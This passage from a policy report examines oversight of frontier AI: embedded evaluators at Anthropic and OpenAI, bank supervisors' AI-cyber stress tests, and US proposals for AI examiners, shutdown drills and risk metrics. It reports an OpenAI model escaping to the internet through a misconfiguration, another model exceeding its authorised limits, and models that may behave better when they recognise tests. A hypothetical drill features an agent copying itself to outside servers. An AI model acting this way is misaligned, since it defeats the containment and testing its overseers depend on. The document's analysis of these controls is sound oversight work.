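
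Six people is still a very small team for such a large company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in big banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that those banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to find real problems where they have time to look and to miss others elsewhere. If such a team reports no problems, it should therefore state what it examined.

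The companies also choose their evaluators, some of which do other business with them. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI subsidiary Faculty. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR comes closer to that standard, but its work depends on access that a company can withdraw.

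An evaluator may soften its reports without being asked. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR acknowledges in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in an earlier pilot. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader who wants to know which company is safest would learn little from a report that avoids such comparisons.

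In its note on testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR discloses that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the note's conclusions or tone, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't settle who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and even an evaluator working inside the company won't learn much from people who avoid the subject. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which might help.

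Neither company has announced that evaluators can delay a release. If the METR team at Anthropic found a serious fault a week before a launch, it could warn the company and later publish its findings, but Anthropic would decide whether to launch. Giving that decision to someone else would require examiners with legal powers.

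## How financial supervisors test institutions against a jump in AI capability

Bank supervisors have no power over AI developers, so they test banks instead of AI models. They examine whether a bank could keep its services running, or restore them quickly, if attackers or the bank's own software suddenly became much more capable. Capital tests don't measure this, because a bank with plenty of capital may still be unable to process payments.

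### What Mythos changed

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Finance ministers and central bankers were about to meet in Washington for the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings, where they expected to discuss the Middle East and government debt. Mythos dominated the talks instead, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. The week before the meetings, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called in the heads of some of the largest Wall Street banks, along with Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve.

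American officials were struck by the model's ability to link several vulnerabilities into one attack without human help. Banks usually fix their worst vulnerabilities first and may leave minor ones for months. This is reasonable while few attackers can combine minor vulnerabilities into a serious attack, but it becomes much riskier once a model can do it for them.

Supervisors also found that they depended on Anthropic to learn how exposed their banks were. A few dozen companies had the model, including JPMorgan Chase, and some US authorities reportedly had it too. Most European regulators had not been able to try it. In the speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reported that banks of all sizes were worried about access.

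In May, the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank regulator, postponed some cyber examinations of the largest banks. Unnamed sources cited in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) said the regulators wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems. They said examiners were still discussing cyber risks with the banks and that a delay did not mean less oversight. The OCC was also trying out Mythos itself.

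A short delay was probably sensible, because the staff who answer an examiner's questions often also repair the systems. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, thought his bank had hundreds of people working on the problem full time. An examination designed before Mythos might also have tested banks against an outdated attacker.

But examinations also find faults that have nothing to do with a particular model, such as a forgotten server or a backup that doesn't work. These faults become more dangerous as attackers improve, so they shouldn't be left for later. Noonan and colleagues don't give a date for resuming the examinations.

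The ECB relaxed only some of its demands on banks. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter to the chief executives of the large banks the ECB supervises, the chair of its supervisory board postponed an annual IT questionnaire from September to February 2027. She also offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. This approach saves staff time, but she still told banks to fix without delay the relevant weaknesses that supervisors had already found.

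### The British, Australian and euro-area exercises

British officials were considering AI stress tests before Mythos. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank's stress tests might start to include AI scenarios, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The Treasury Committee called for such tests in January 2026.

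The Bank now plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the scenario will involve AI-related operational disruption. The Bank will examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond and restore their services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

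Business Quarter mentions neither a pass mark nor a penalty for doing badly. Existing British rules provide a possible pass mark, the impact tolerance, which is the maximum length or amount of disruption that a firm judges tolerable for an important service such as payments. A firm that exceeds its tolerance in a real incident can face regulatory consequences, and its senior managers may have to show that they took reasonable steps to protect it, according to *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of a consultation that British regulators opened in November.

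Supervisors could reasonably choose not to punish poor results in a first test, since firms will be more open about their weaknesses if disclosing them carries no penalty. But supervisors would then need another way to make firms fix the problems the test reveals, such as setting a deadline and repeating the failed part of the test.

The Bank is also testing other parts of the system. It is updating CBEST, a programme in which security specialists imitate real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do. In October, an industry group rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider. An exercise planned for December will test how the authorities themselves would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once.

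The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees banks, insurers and pension funds, will model AI-driven disruption for the first time in its 2027 stress test. *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reports that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore. This matters for the scenario because a regulator may have little power over a foreign supplier that is slow to repair its software.

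APRA's tests in 2024 and 2025 included 10% unemployment, a 40% fall in house prices and a cyber incident at a critical service provider. Insurance Business' *APRA flags rising AI and cyber risks* reports that the participating banks could absorb the losses and keep lending. In November 2026, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that large institutions were not adequately prepared for the growing risks from AI, according to UA.News' *Australia's regulator to conduct AI risk stress tests*. Both findings can be true, because a bank may be able to absorb the losses from an outage but still be unable to restore service.

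APRA is asking firms whether they can restore operations quickly and keep serving customers, which suggests that the 2027 test should measure both. The accounts by Recamara and UA.News don't identify the participants or the consequences of a poor result. If APRA reports only financial losses, the test could miss the operational weakness that worries Lonsdale.

The ECB has asked banks for action plans instead of running a common test. Buch gave them until 31 October 2026 to submit plans with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The priorities include fixing vulnerabilities faster, detecting attacks and checking that suppliers can keep up. She suggests exercises that simulate large numbers of high-speed attacks, break-ins through previously unknown flaws, ransomware, and the failure of a supplier or cloud service.

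Each bank discusses its plan with its supervisory team, which monitors progress. The ECB will compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. Buch does not specify a penalty for a weak plan, but the ECB can use its ordinary powers to make a bank fix its controls.

Supervisors can tell from a plan whether a bank has assigned people and money to a problem, but not whether its backups work. By October, euro-area supervisors were also asking banks to map their use of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, cites a source who said significant gaps remained at some firms.

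A scenario based on what Mythos could do in April 2026 may be much too mild by June 2027. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, hacking ability would be about eight times greater by then. Supervisors can partly avoid this problem by starting the scenario after the attackers have got in. Buch likewise advises banks to assume that attackers will breach their outer defences. This kind of scenario tests whether the bank can recover, regardless of how the attackers got in, so the result should stay useful for longer than a test of whether attackers can get in.

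### A patching backlog and an outage

Suppose a bank normally learns of 20 serious software flaws a week and can repair 25. Then new AI models raise the number it learns of to 70 a week for four weeks. This 3.5-fold increase is roughly the size of the jump in severe vulnerabilities that large organisations disclosed in June 2026.

If a flaws arrive each week during the wave, n arrive in a normal week and the bank can repair c, a wave of w weeks leaves this backlog:

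B = w · (a − c)

Once the wave ends, the bank needs B / (c − n) weeks to clear it.

| Repairs per week | Backlog after the wave | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 180 flaws | 36 weeks |
| 30 | 160 flaws | 16 weeks |
| 50 | 80 flaws | under 3 weeks |

A bank that looks well staffed in normal times can take most of a year to recover from a one-month surge in flaws. Five more repairs a week would cut that time by more than half, because recovery time depends on how much faster the bank repairs flaws than new ones arrive. A supervisor who asked only whether the bank had kept up with repairs last year would not learn how long it would take to recover from a surge.

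Waiting is dangerous because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published patch. Frontier models help them turn new patches into working attacks within hours, according to A&O Shearman. The bank can reduce the danger by patching systems connected to the internet first, as Buch recommends. If one flaw in five affects those systems, 14 arrive each week during the wave, and the bank can patch them all. But the backlog is still 180 flaws, all now inside the network, where an attacker with a stolen password could exploit them.

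*BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the Bank of England expects firms to need more frequent software updates, which can themselves disrupt services. If one update in 500 causes an outage, a bank making 25 updates a week will have an outage about every 20 weeks, and a bank making 50 will have one about every ten weeks.

Suppose that attackers use one of the unrepaired flaws to reach the payment system, and the bank takes payments offline to stop them. Its impact tolerance for payments is 24 hours, counted from when the service stops. The table shows how long recovery takes in three situations.

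| Step | Ordinary backups work | Attackers damaged the backups | Separate recovery system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what the attackers reached | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Replace stolen passwords and keys | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Rebuild the system or switch to another | 8 hours | 48 hours | 3 hours |
| Restore and check payment records | 4 hours | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 22 hours | 78 hours | 17 hours |

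The bank recovers within its tolerance with two hours to spare if its backups work, but exceeds the tolerance by more than two days if the attackers damaged them. An exercise that assumes the backups are intact would therefore leave out the most important failure.

The result also depends on the attackers' AI. A&O Shearman explains that AI agents try many routes into a system in parallel, so the bank has far more activity to investigate before it can be confident about what happened. If the first step takes 12 hours instead of six, the bank with working backups needs 28 hours and fails, even though it passed before and hasn't changed since. The bank with a separate recovery system needs 23 hours and still narrowly passes.

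British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine such systems, which they call "bare metal" recovery plans. These run independently of a bank's main technology, so they can take over if that technology fails. Khaleej Times reports that they are expensive to build and maintain, and that the authorities intend to work with the industry instead of introducing new requirements. In this example, the separate system would restore payments 61 hours sooner if attackers damaged the ordinary backups. Supervisors could use an exercise to assess whether the faster recovery is worth the cost.

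The bank might use AI to speed up its own investigation. But if the tool saves six hours and misses one stolen account, the bank may reconnect its payment system while the attackers still have access. A good exercise would plant traces of a few stolen accounts and measure how many the investigators miss and how long they take.

Banks that each pass a stress test alone may still fail when they are all hit at once. Suppose three banks have separate recovery systems and would each need 23 hours to recover, including a 12-hour investigation by the same outside specialists. If the specialists can help only one bank at a time, the second bank needs 35 hours and the third 47. Shared software and cloud services create the same problem. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank of England has pointed to recent outages at Microsoft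 and Google as a reason not to depend on one provider.

Supervisors also need to check the tolerance itself. If the bank had set it at 72 hours, it could have passed with the same 28-hour outage. Supervisors should ask how long customers could withstand an outage, such as people with no cash who can't make card payments.

### Trading agents that act alike

A jump in capability could also disrupt markets without any attack. If many firms use AI agents to trade and the agents react to bad news in the same way, they may all sell at once, which regulators call herding. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England official, listed herding among the risks of AI at the 2025 hearing.

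Suppose 100 firms each use a trading agent, and each agent has a 10% chance of selling after a certain piece of news. On average, ten agents sell, but the chance of a mass sale depends heavily on whether the agents decide independently. In the table, agents that share a model always make the same decision.

| How the agents decide | At least 20 sell | At least 40 sell | All 100 sell |
|---|---|---|---|
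| Independently | 0.2% | almost never | almost never |
| Five models, each used by 20 firms | 41% | 8% | 0.001% |
| One model used by all firms | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A supervisor who tested one firm would see a 10% chance of selling in every case, so the test couldn't reveal the danger. The supervisor would have to give all the agents the same simulated crash and count how many sold together. The simulation should also let prices fall as agents sell, since the first sales may trigger others.

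Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes. Two firms can use the same model with different instructions, data and loss limits, and human traders also herd. Using more varied models makes it less likely that everyone sells at once, but in this example, replacing one model with five makes moderate sell-offs more common.

People may not be able to stop a sell-off by AI agents in time. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human to check every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Cyprus Mail. Switching off all the agents could also deepen the sell-off if some of them would have been buying, so a simulation should also test the effect of switching them off.

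The Bank of England's system-wide test is the natural place for such a simulation. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, cites a person familiar with the matter who said turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next round. The Bank had not decided by October.

In the current round, which concerns private markets, the scenario is that AI companies lose value and AI development slows. A firm could do well in that test and still be badly exposed to AI that improves too fast, much as Silicon Valley Bank might have passed a test in which interest rates fell. Supervisors need separate scenarios for an AI slump and a jump in AI capability.

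### Who checks the models that banks use

Banks have to manage the risks from the AI they use as well as from the AI that attackers use. In April 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation amended their guidance on model risk. This guidance covers the models that banks use to make decisions and estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default. The regulators clarified that it does not apply to AI agents or to generative AI, which produces text, code or images.

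Bowman argues that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. She has a point. A bank can compare a loan-default model's predictions with what borrowers later do, but a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, and its tasks often have no single right answer. The supplier may also change the model without involving the bank. Applying the old checks strictly could delay useful tools, including those that help banks find their own vulnerabilities.

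But removing the poorly fitting guidance still leaves banks without guidance suited to generative AI and agents. Bowman expects them to rely on other risk-management and governance practices. By October, the same three regulators were asking banks how they limit agents, monitor the agents' decisions and shut them down, as Khaleej Times reports, but had not told banks what to do.

The regulators could start narrowly by expecting banks to retest when a supplier replaces a model. The bank would repeat a fixed set of tasks on the new version before giving it the old version's permissions. For example, the tests should confirm that an agent allowed to freeze suspicious payments doesn't freeze too many legitimate ones. A better model might be more accurate and still need tighter limits, because it could also find ways to take actions the bank had not expected.

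British banks also check AI models mostly by themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has told lenders that their monitoring of AI models was "not frequent enough". Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and one of the government's AI "champions" for financial services, proposed independent tests of widely used models. FStech's *UK weighs standardised testing regime for bank AI models* reports that she considered AISI the most obvious body to lead the work and called her discussions with it positive. But a government spokesperson said ministers were not exploring expanding AISI's remit to include such tests.

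That reluctance is understandable, because AISI already has to keep up with frontier models, and routine testing for banks could take staff away from that work. Rees also advised against giving the task to a regulator of one industry, since hospitals and insurers use the same models. This leaves no obvious body to do the testing unless the government creates one or pays AISI to expand.

Shared tests would still be useful. If 50 banks use the same model, it makes little sense for all 50 to check separately whether it leaks confidential text or ignores limits on its permissions. Small banks may not be able to run these checks. A shared tester could also compare each new version with the last and warn every bank about any changes.

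Banks could mistake a pass in the common tests for proof that their own systems were safe. A model that behaves well in those tests can behave differently once a bank connects it to customer accounts and gives it new instructions. Rees intended the common tests as a fail-safe alongside banks' own controls, and supervisors would have to keep checking that banks used them that way.

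## Proposals for supervisory stress tests of AI developers

Several American proposals from 2026 would create a supervisor for AI developers, similar to the supervisors banks have. They differ on who should employ the testers, whether to test the model or the people who run it, and who can stop a release after a bad result. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Why examiners would stay all year

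Outsiders mostly test a model shortly before its release. Under continuous supervision, a permanent team would follow one company all year, with a legal right to read its documents, question its staff and attend its meetings. The Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks this way, and in 2014 it had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important.

Supporters argue that AI shares the features that justify this expense in banking. Companies can benefit from preparing for a predictable test, outsiders struggle to understand their systems, and serious problems can arise between scheduled inspections. Developers also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a test just before release may come too late. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government could afford a team for each.

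A team that knows one company well can still miss a weakness that all companies share. After 2008, bank supervisors responded to this by examining the same question at many banks at once, and an AI supervisor could do the same with AI developers.

Examiners' right to information matters more than whether they work inside the company. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners inside banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. AI examiners might need to be on site mainly to study a model's internals, because giving them their own copy would create another target for theft.

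### Hughes and the shutdown drill

In the *Financial Times* in September 2026, Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposed that resident examiners work alongside AI companies' staff from the earliest stages of a model's design. A new federal office would write the rules the examiners enforce. The examiners would also run stress tests in which each company would have to show, in a scenario it had not seen beforehand, that its staff could override or shut down an AI system that had gained control of a power grid, a payment network or a transport system.

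Hughes justifies the surprise by comparing it with the Fed's annual stress test, but he wrongly says that the Fed keeps its scenarios secret so that banks can't rehearse. The Fed publishes its scenarios, and all it used to keep secret was parts of its models.

His proposal doesn't depend on the comparison, because surprise matters more in a drill than in a capital test. A bank still has to find the capital or buy hedges even if it knows which recession is coming, but a developer that knows the date of a drill can put its best engineers on duty that day.

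Suppose a company must cut off a system within 15 minutes of the first alert. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, examiners simulate an agent that has started copying itself to outside servers. The engineer on duty notices after four minutes, spends 20 minutes trying to reach someone with the authority to stop the system, and then takes two minutes to cut it off. The company fails because the shutdown took 26 minutes, even though its technology worked. If the engineer had been allowed to decide alone, the shutdown would have taken six minutes and the company would have passed.

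A capability evaluation would not reveal that fault, and a law that only required an off switch might not either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems. A drill would show whether anyone could use that capability in time.

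Hughes's scenarios also raise a problem he doesn't address. If an AI system runs part of a power grid, switching it off may cause a blackout. The examiners would need to test the grid operator as well as the developer, and count the damage from the shutdown. The drill also wouldn't cover copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

### Mehta's three measures

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a system closer to the capital formula that the Fed applies to banks. It covers the models that companies use internally, and it combines an early-warning network with safeguards that get stricter as a model scores worse on three measures.

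In the early-warning network, company staff, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous findings to a public coordinator, which would pass them to working groups that had already planned their responses. The coordinator could notice, for example, that the same jailbreak worked on two companies' systems, which neither company would see on its own.

The first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

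ECAR = C · A · R

C is the amount of computing used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. It multiplies each group's hours h by a weight for its independence, ι, and another for its access to the model, α:

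CRTH = Σ h · ι · α

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts, in unfamiliar situations and on long tasks.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent that about 400 employees use. He puts C at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A at 0.70 and R at 0.15, which gives an ECAR of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The supervisor uses these upper values and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵.

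The table shows the agent's red-team hours.

| Testers and their access | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors, can fine-tune the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute, can only send it requests | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.75. The agent has 588 hours and scores 0.62, so it falls short on both. The company must isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the software pipeline, add no users or tools, and submit to an independent evaluation. Mehta stresses that all these thresholds and weights are placeholders.

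One attractive feature is that secrecy puts the company at a disadvantage. If the company disclosed enough to lower the upper values to 0.75 for A and 0.20 for R, ECAR would be 4.5 × 10²⁵ and the agent would leave the strictest tier. Giving the government institute full access would also make each of the institute's hours count 2.5 times as much.

### Can anyone measure them?

Computing power is the easiest part of ECAR to measure, though adjusting it for efficiency takes judgement. Autonomy and reach are much harder because there is no agreed scale for either. Mehta suggests tables of standard rules so that any trained evaluator would assign the same values. He also wants companies to publish their own estimate next to the standard one, as a check on gaming.

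Because A and R are defined relative to the industry leader, a capability shock can move an existing agent to a less strict tier without making it any less dangerous. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the upper value of A for the agent in the example would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43. Its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, taking it out of the strictest tier. An absolute scale would avoid this.

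ECAR could also miss a shock from a better harness, because C wouldn't change. Mehta's proposal partly addresses this by tightening controls as soon as a capability test gives a dangerous result. He would also raise requirements across the industry when capabilities surge, as measured by an index based on total ECAR, test results and benchmark trends.

Red-team hours are easy to count, but they measure effort rather than results. An hour in which testers break the safeguards adds as much to CRTH as an hour in which they find nothing. The six hours in which AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards would therefore have improved the model's score. Mehta acknowledges that a highly tested model isn't always safer and argues only that an untested one is more uncertain.

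Testing hours would be more informative alongside what the testers found. If skilled attackers with a steady chance of success find nothing serious in 300 hours, their rate of finding such flaws is probably below one per 100 hours, at 95% confidence. This is some evidence of safety, at least against attackers of the same skill, but only until the model or its safeguards change. Hours from before a major change should therefore no longer count.

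A company could also meet the target with its own staff. The agent in the example is 412 weighted hours short, which the company's team could make up with 1,373 more hours of testing. Ten people working full time could do that in three and a half weeks without any outsider seeing the model. A supervisor could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of independent hours. It would also have to decide how to count hours for an automated attacker that can run a thousand attempts at once.

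ARS is the most relevant of the three, but a single average can hide the worst behaviour. A model that behaves safely in 95% of ordinary conversations and 29% of long agent tasks would score 0.62 if both counted equally, the same as a model that behaves safely in 62% of each. The first model might be safe enough to use as a chatbot but not as an agent. A model might also recognise the standard test suite and behave better during it.

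Mehta's three measures impose no scenario, so they aren't a stress test by themselves. He proposes to check them with exercises that simulate events such as an employee trying to steal a model or capabilities surging at several companies at once, and to measure how quickly people respond. He also wants these exercises to test the measures before anyone relies on them, in response to the worry that formulas borrowed from banking would give false assurance. He suggests a voluntary pilot because neither of the American agencies he has in mind can currently demand the reports.

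### Examiners and a separate test team

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the government examine AI companies and test their models, with different people doing each job. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework that meets minimum federal standards.

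Testers can discover that a model crossed a threshold and the company did not respond, while examiners can discover that the company never ran the test it promised.

ARI uses a fictional developer called Unicorn AI to show how supervisory stress tests might work. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works inside the company and learns enough about it to ask why an evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two. Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. A separate team from a national laboratory then has 30 days to test the model without its safeguards, in a government-controlled environment, using tests Unicorn has never seen.

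The testers get further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's own team did, and find that the model has crossed a threshold. Unicorn thinks its existing safeguards are enough. The lead examiner sends the company a findings letter, and it has seven days to respond with a plan. Meanwhile, Unicorn's own published framework prohibits it from using the model internally. The dispute takes a few weeks and never becomes public.

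This proposal has the most complete procedure for a failed test. It would also prevent a company from unilaterally declaring a dispute about safeguards settled and going ahead, a problem that GPT-5.5 exposed.

The story's timing is less convincing. Unicorn must repeat the test before releasing the model publicly. Two 30-day tests take 60 days, while models now lead the Epoch Capabilities Index for a median of about seven weeks. Developers would resist such a delay, although the second test could be shorter if little had changed.

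Unicorn also doesn't need approval to train a model, although agents can cause harm during training and evaluation, before a company formally deploys them. The resident examiners might notice poor containment at that stage. The blueprint also lets the government halt development in an emergency, but only if the danger is severe and imminent.

### An industry body like FINRA

Another group of proposals would give much of the work to a private body funded by the AI industry. They are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can overrule it.

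Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test AI models in July 2026. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Testing could become compulsory once it had proved effective. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing the plan.

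*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) adds many details that those plans left out. Companies would have to join the body, and its staff would audit them from the choice of training data onwards. Models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own employees used them. A company that disputed a finding could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the agency would handle large fines and suspensions. The agency could also write a rule itself if the industry failed to produce an adequate one.

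The main attraction is that the body could pay engineers competitive salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. Twelve such engineers would cost about $12 million a year, more than the US testing centre's entire annual allocation of $10 million. A levy on computing providers could cover these salaries without making the body dependent on any single developer.

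FINRA's own record is mixed at best. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that advises securities litigators identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has complained that some large firms find it cheaper to pay its fines than to follow the rules.

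Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected to Hassabis's plan starting out as voluntary and called for a precise timetable for making it compulsory. That seems right for stress tests in particular, because a company that expected to fail a voluntary test would have an obvious reason not to take it.

### What Congress was considering by December

Several proposals had reached Congress by autumn 2026, but only some were bills. The FRONTIER Act was the furthest developed of those that called for continuing outside reviews. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the act's text came from a broader AI bill and became a separate bill in July. The act would require the largest developers to hire federally accredited evaluators, and would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency.

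Hughes criticises the bill for letting companies hire their own evaluators, as banks once hired the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The bill also creates no dedicated supervisor or resident examiners.

Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and to hold a committee session in September to amend it. Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting the bill in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that she might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

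The American AI Security Act would send models to the National Security Agency for review before release. The bill was before two House committees. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The negotiators also discussed whether the government would have to go through a court to block a model.

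Other plans existed only as outlines. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* calls for federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities. They would check safeguards against a published scale of hazard levels, like the scales the government uses for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework goes further and would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her framework doesn't define "AI company".

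On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for a law. It includes embedded evaluators, independent tests and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas should go into a final law. Bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

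Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives. But President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would therefore need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

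### What happens after a failed test

The table compares the more detailed proposals.

| Proposal | Who tests | What they test | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's resident examiners | Federal examiners | Whether staff can override or shut down a system | The company must fix the fault |
| Mehta's three measures | Company and outside testers; a public coordinator checks | Possible damage, testing effort, consistency of behaviour | Tighter limits on internal use |
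| ARI's blueprint | Resident examiners and a federal test team | The company's conduct and the model's abilities | Findings letter, required fixes, no deployment meanwhile |
| Thomas's industry body | The body's own staff | The company's practices and the model's safety | Extra tests or monitoring; fines or suspension by the agency |
| FRONTIER Act | Accredited evaluators that the company hires | The company's safety measures | Emergency suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
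| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Help with cyberattacks and weapons | Release generally waits for the agency's recommended changes |

Publishing a bad result is the mildest consequence, and it can work if customers or investors react, but a detailed account of a weakness can also help attackers. ARI would keep disputes like Unicorn's private but use what examiners learn to raise the minimum standards for everyone. That protects sensitive details, but the public couldn't tell whether examiners were strict or lenient. A supervisor could publish how many serious faults it found at each company and how long each took to fix, without describing the faults.

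Requiring a fix works well when people know how to solve the problem, as with the engineer who needed permission at 3 a.m. It is less useful when nobody knows how to make a model behave reliably, and the supervisor then needs to limit what the model can do until someone finds out. Mehta's controls are good examples, because they let the company keep using a model for research while removing the model's access to the software pipeline.

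OpenAI has already imposed such limits on itself. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, after one of its internal models used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access in September 2026.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in OpenAI's internal tests.

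OpenAI withheld a valuable model because of its own test results, though no law required it to. This weakens the claim that developers will always release whatever they build. But outsiders don't know what pass mark OpenAI used or how far the model fell short. Such decisions also depend on the quality of the tests, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra had missed the unrequested attacks that AISI found.

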